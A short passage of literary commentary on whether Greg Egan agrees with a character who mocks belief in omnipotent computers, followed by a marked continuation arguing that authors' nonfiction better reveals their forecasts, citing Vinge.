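*Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”* attributes one remark to Egan more cautiously. The sheriff ends the story by mocking people who believe that computers will become omnipotent. The reply notes that characters don't generally speak for their authors, but argues that it is reasonable in context to suppose that Egan agrees with her. Egan had said much the same thing in interviews fifteen years earlier, which supports that reading.

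An author's nonfiction is usually a better source for their forecasts than their fiction. In *True Names*, Vinge had to decide whether Erythrina would give up her power, but in his 1993 essay he could leave his question about fellow-feeling unanswered.
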